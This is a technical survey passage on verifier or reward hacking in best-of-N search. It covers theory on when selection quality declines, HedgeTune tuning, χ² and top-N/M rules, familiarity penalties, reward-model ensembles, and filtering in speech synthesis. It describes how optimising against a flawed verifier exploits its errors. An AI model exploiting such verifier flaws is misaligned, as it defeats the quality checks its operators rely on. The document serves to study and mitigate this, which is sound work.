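According to the theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", expected quality under its conditions rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson meet the first two conditions, but the guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n. Yano and colleagues found the same four patterns for right and wrong answers. Despite the theorem's title, a decline is certain only if the verifier's errors have a particular shape.

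The theorem seems to need one more condition. Suppose average quality at score quantile u is 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, which is bounded and never negative. Expected quality under best-of-N is then 0.150 for one draw, 0.160 for two, 0.151 for ten and 0.158 for a hundred. Expected quality therefore has two turning points as N grows, a peak at two draws and a trough at ten.

A narrower version does hold. If r(u) is average quality at quantile u, the slope of expected quality with respect to N is

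∫₀¹ r′(u) · uᴺ · (−ln u) du.

As N grows, uᴺ moves the weight steadily towards the highest scores, and the slope can change sign no more often than r′ does. Best-of-N therefore has at most one turning point if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Many verifiers probably meet that condition, with quality rising with the score until the exploitable outputs at the top. A verifier with separate flaws at middling and high scores might not meet it.

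### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for setting N, μ or λ. It needs a set of outputs that each have a verifier score and a trusted quality score, but no access to the generator. It converts the verifier's scores to quantiles, then solves for the setting at which the slope of expected quality is zero. For soft best-of-n, that happens when score and quality are no longer correlated, on average, among the candidates a pool would deliver.

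In one of the paper's toy examples, quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the output's percentile by verifier score, written as a fraction. Quality therefore peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. Expected quality under best-of-N is proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)), which is highest at N = 12 and N = 13. At those values, expected quality is 68% of the highest possible quality, compared with 19% for a single draw and 32% for 80 draws.

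Labels are harder to obtain in practice than in the toy example, because very few randomly chosen outputs score as highly as a search's winners. Labelling the winners at several values of N, as described earlier, avoids this problem and shows the whole curve, so the operator can tell a peak from a trough.

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They then corrupted the verifier so that, among the top-scoring summaries, its scores fell as true quality rose. With only the scores of the top 5% corrupted, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N when there were roughly 50 or more candidates. A pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one summary with a corrupted score.

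In the second experiment, the researchers trained small verifiers on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of responses labelled by AlpacaRM, a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. For some verifiers, they first flipped a quarter of the labels. They then tested each search method on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt. Verifier hacking was worse with flipped labels and with less training data. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak quality as best-of-N and then stayed nearly level as the pool grew. With some verifiers, quality fell as soon as there was more than one candidate, and the best setting was λ = 0, which picks a candidate at random.

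Soft selection therefore mainly protects against setting N too high. An operator who knows the best N can reach about the same quality with fewer samples, so soft selection is most useful when the best N varies between requests or when the samples have already been drawn for another reason.

### Two measures of a verifier's error

Theorists disagree about whether any selection rule can outperform best-of-N when N is chosen well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that one can. They measure the verifier's error as ε², the mean squared difference between score and true quality over ordinary outputs of the base model, and success as expected quality compared with that of a better distribution that the search tries to match.

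The argument depends on how much selection can increase the verifier's average error. If ε is the verifier's typical error on ordinary outputs and C is the average factor by which selection multiplied the probability of the delivered outputs, the average error on the delivered outputs is at most ε√C. For best-of-N, C is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. A verifier with a typical error of 0.05 could be wrong by up to 0.14 on average at N = 16 and by up to 0.57 at N = 256. These are worst cases, which occur only if the errors are concentrated in the outputs that selection favors.

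In the worst case, every selection rule falls short of the target distribution by an amount proportional to ε. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do worse, with a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3) even at the best N. If ε is 0.001, the shortfall is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N does worse because it can find better outputs only by increasing N, which also raises the limit on how far the search can favour a mistake.

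Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the average score. The penalty is a weight β multiplied by the χ²-divergence from the base model, which depends on the average factor C, whereas KL divergence depends on the average logarithm of the factor. Doubling a large N adds about 0.7 nats to the KL divergence but roughly doubles the χ²-divergence. The resulting rule multiplies an output's probability by

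max(0, (V − τ)/β),

where τ is a cut-off score. It works like this:

1. Draw N candidates and choose τ so that the factor averages 1 across them.
2. Draw a second batch of up to N. Accept each candidate with a probability proportional to its factor, and deliver the first one accepted.
3. If the whole batch fails, deliver one further draw without selection.

Because scores have an upper limit, β also limits the largest factor, no matter how many candidates the program draws. Quality can still fall toward the guaranteed level as N grows, but not below it. The method can take about twice as many draws as best-of-N with the same N, and the operator still has to tune β.

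Sriraman and Block measure both verifier error and success differently. They define verifier error as the probability that the verifier's ranking of two ordinary outputs differs from their ranking by true quality, with ties counting half. They measure success by win rate, judged by true quality. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

How much verifier errors hurt a search depends on whether it is judged by expected quality or win rate. Suppose nearly all outputs are worth about 1, but one in a thousand is worth 100. A search that misses the rare output and delivers the next best loses about 99% of the achievable value, yet its win rate is still 99.9%. The worst cases behind Huang and colleagues' lower bound rely on verifier errors about outputs like this, which account for much of the expected quality but are so rare in the base model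 that misjudging them barely affects the win rate.

If every output is either right or wrong, win rate and expected quality rank searches the same way, and best-of-N with the right N is optimal by either measure. The disagreement therefore matters little for maths answers. It matters for graded outputs when the size of a difference counts, for instance when one offensive reply does as much harm as hundreds of dull ones. An operator should then track average value or average harm, since a high win rate could hide rare but serious harms. Block is an author of both papers, so the second is better read as revising the first's assumptions than as a rival group's reply. Both conclude that too large an N can cause verifier hacking.

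Sriraman and Block propose a rule for avoiding that decline. The program draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. With N = 256 and M = 16, it chooses from the 16 highest-scoring candidates. The part of the guarantee that reflects verifier errors depends only on M, and the only part that depends on N shrinks as N grows. However, the operator has to tune M instead of N, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern.

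The table compares all these rules on the worked example of rise and fall. It shows the share of good outputs under each rule near its best setting, at half that strength and at double. The last three rules choose from 10,000 candidates.

| Rule | Half strength | Near the best setting | Double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with 12, 24 or 48 candidates | 92.0% | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 5, 10 or 20 | 88.6% | 98.3% | 96.4% |
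| χ² rule, β = 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 | 75.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Random pick from the top 40%, 20% or 10% | 50.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The gain over a well-tuned best-of-N is only one or two percentage points, and all three alternatives do worse than best-of-N when set too weakly. The example also favors the last two rules, because its good outputs all have the same score, so a cut-off just below that score separates them from the rest.

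Published experiments are consistent with at most a small advantage for Huang and colleagues' rule over best-of-N. Huang and colleagues tested several generators on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an open verifier called OASST. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while their rule's accuracy stayed nearly level and, in several tests, peaked higher. Sriraman and Block argue from the same results that best-of-N with the best N mostly did better, either reaching higher accuracy or needing fewer samples.

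### Penalising what the verifier doesn't know

The rules so far use only the verifier's score, so they can't distinguish a good output from a bad one with the same score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a second signal by penalising individual outputs that look unfamiliar to the verifier. They object that the χ² rule restrains all departures from the base model alike, including those that lead to better answers.

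As the verifier reads an answer, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers that represents the text. Yu and colleagues trained a small second network to predict one layer's numbers, using only ordinary answers from the base model. Its predictions are accurate for answers like those and poor for unusual ones, so a larger error indicates a less familiar answer. The search subtracts a multiple of this error from the verifier's score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

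Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels, and the extra scoring takes about as much compute as running the verifier. Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the OASST verifier and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers, so the other two test sets, competition maths and a mix of hard reasoning tasks, differed from its training data.

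| Problems | Selection by | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Verifier | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Familiarity | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Verifier | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Familiarity | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Verifier | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Familiarity | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. On the two harder sets, ignoring the verifier's score altogether worked best. This is stronger evidence against this verifier than for familiarity as a general guide to quality, because the most typical answer to a hard problem is often wrong.

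Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed form, and in the paper's main example, the solution the verifier scored highest was long, wrong and did not follow this form. The penalty moved it from first to 996th of 1,000. A few lines of code could reject answers without the required ending, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain would remain after that simpler check.

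Two further tests support the mechanism. When the small network learned to predict the output of a randomly initialised network, accuracy at 512 candidates reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it learned to predict the verifier's own features. Larger predictors also did worse, although they matched the features more closely. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger predictors became accurate on unusual answers too, which removed the contrast the method relies on.

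### Several verifiers at once

If verifiers make different mistakes, they are unlikely to all overrate the same candidate. Two 2023 papers tested this on text by combining reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) reported that this reduces verifier hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues) concluded that ensembles reduce it but do not eliminate it.

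The toy model from earlier sections explains the remaining problem. Suppose each verifier's score is quality plus an error, part of which all the verifiers share. Averaging several scores shrinks only the part they don't share. The table gives the quality gain from best-of-16 when quality and each verifier's total error have a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect verifier, the gain would be 1.77.

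| Share of error variance in common | 1 verifier | 5 verifiers | 20 verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| Half | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| All | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If verifiers share half of their error, even an unlimited number of them would gain only 1.44. Reward models trained from the same starting network on the same preference data may well share more than half. If the people who labelled the data preferred long answers, each model learns that preference, even if the models' random starting points differ.

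For rare faults, selecting by the lowest score in the ensemble can be safer than selecting by the average, because a candidate then needs a high score from every verifier. Suppose each verifier in the worked example gives a top score to 0.1% of outputs that are bad, but only a tenth of those outputs get a top score from all of them. Selecting by the lowest score then makes the exploitable outputs ten times rarer, which delays the decline by roughly a factor of ten but doesn't prevent it. However, a single verifier that scores too harshly can eliminate a good candidate.

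Some systems score each output with several verifiers and subtract a penalty when the scores differ. This catches errors made by only some of the verifiers, but not errors they all share, because a shared error doesn't make the scores differ.

The results from Iyengar and from Pombal and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that language-model judges on a panel often make the same errors. The audio rank ensemble, by contrast, did well by combining verifiers that measure different qualities. Adding a verifier that measures something different therefore usually helps more than adding another copy. Five small speech models add little to the compute for generation, but five reward models as large as the generator would do roughly five times as much arithmetic as the generator does for each candidate. Any evaluator added to the ensemble can also no longer serve as the held-out judge.

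### Rejecting failures instead of chasing the maximum

A verifier that can't rank good outputs reliably may still detect bad ones. A program can use it as a filter, drawing candidates until one passes and returning that one. Outputs that pass the filter keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

A filter that keeps the first passing draw has a KL divergence of −ln p from the unfiltered model, where p is the share of draws that pass. For a sentence whose readings fail 27% of the time, that is 0.31 nats, and the filter needs 1.4 draws on average. Best-of-4 can shift outputs by up to 0.64 nats and always takes four draws. The filter's shift grows as the standard for passing rises, but not with the number of draws allowed.

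Asaria and colleagues tested something close to this on four speech models that use three different audio codecs. Each model read 120 sentences from LibriSpeech three times. The table shows how often the result was a catastrophic failure, such as a silent or badly garbled recording. The last column gives the failure rate for one draw after the model was trained further on selected recordings.

| Model | One draw | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | One draw after training |
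|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Orpheus-3B | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| CSM-1B | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Llasa-3B | 10.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 14.2% |

A second draw removed every observed failure for three of the models, but with 120 sentences, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Llasa-3B had a tighter limit on recording length, which may have cut some recordings short, so its higher rates are weak evidence that the larger model is less reliable.

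Failures were concentrated in certain sentences. On the hard prompts tested with Llasa-1B, 27% of single draws failed. If every prompt had been equally likely to fail, two draws in a row for the same prompt would have failed 7% of the time, but they failed 15% of the time. A program should therefore limit its attempts and report sentences that keep failing, because more draws won't help with a word the model can't pronounce.

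Asaria and colleagues' program delivered the candidate with the fewest word errors, rather than using the recogniser purely as a filter. This favours speech that is easy to transcribe, though only slightly with so few candidates, and delivering the first recording that passes would avoid the effect. They call their results an upper bound because the recogniser needs the target text, but a speech synthesiser always has that text, so this is no obstacle in normal use. The main weakness is that the same recogniser also graded the recordings.

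Training on selected recordings roughly halved Llasa-1B's failures on hard prompts, but Orpheus-3B's failures rose from 3 of 360 recordings (0.8%) to 12 (3.3%). Asaria and colleagues explain that training can make a model slightly worse when it has almost no failures to correct. This explanation doesn't fit Llasa-3B, which had the most failures of the four models and also got worse, although that change is small enough to be noise.

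Using rejected recordings as negative examples made no clear difference. On the hard prompts, 9.6% of recordings failed after training on good examples alone and 8.3% after training on pairs of good and bad ones. Three rounds of fresh sampling and training brought the failure rate down to between 1% and 3%, but on only 78 recordings. An operator can check whether such training is worthwhile by comparing single draws before and after it, on both ordinary and hard inputs.

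### Meeting a target and changing little else

More than one candidate may pass a filter, so the selector must still choose which to deliver. *VoDER-Cal*, the selector from *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, makes this choice to limit side effects. It handles requests to change a voice in one respect, such as making it deeper. The study first measured what three speech systems changed when they followed such requests by comparing each output with a neutral reading of the same text in the same voice.

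Side effects were common even without selection. Depending on the system and the request, 55% to 96% of outputs that clearly responded to the request also changed substantially in at least one other measure, such as pace or loudness. This range excludes one combination of system and request that had only two such outputs. Candidates for the same request differed in how much else they changed, so a search could look for those that changed little else.

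The selector draws three candidates and works in two stages:

1. It keeps the candidates that respond to the request by more than the normal variation between readings and by at least 75% as much as the strongest candidate. They must also preserve the words and the speaker's identity.
2. It delivers the one whose other measured features changed least from the neutral reading. If no candidate passes the first stage, it delivers nothing.

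The study compared this rule with one that delivered the strongest response among the same passing candidates. It measured side effects as changes in features not used for selection, each scaled by a fixed amount such as 3 semitones of pitch or 0.8 words per second. The average change was 0.344 for the strongest response and 0.276 for *VoDER-Cal*. Oracle selection on those features reached 0.225, so *VoDER-Cal* achieved 57% of the possible reduction. It kept 99% of the strongest available response on average.

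Ten listeners compared the two rules' choices on 45 requests. They judged the *VoDER-Cal* choice closer to the neutral voice in 63% of comparisons and the strongest response closer in 10%, and heard no difference in the rest. When they judged how well the voice expressed the request, they heard no difference in nearly half of the comparisons and more often favoured the strongest response in the others. Listeners could therefore sometimes hear a loss of less than 1% on the automatic measure.

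The rule did not make more requests succeed. With *VoDER-Cal*, 14.3% of requests met every criterion, compared with 14.1% with the strongest response, a difference well within the noise. The increase from 4.8% with a single draw came almost entirely from having three candidates. For 69% of requests, no candidate passed the first stage, so a working system would need a larger pool, a lower standard or a fallback output.

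The same approach could work for an ordinary search. A program could keep every reading that passes the word check and deliver the one whose pace and pitch are closest to the base model's usual values for that voice. This requires a measurement for each trait to be preserved. Always aiming for the same average would also make readings more alike, a problem that choosing at random among the passing readings avoids.
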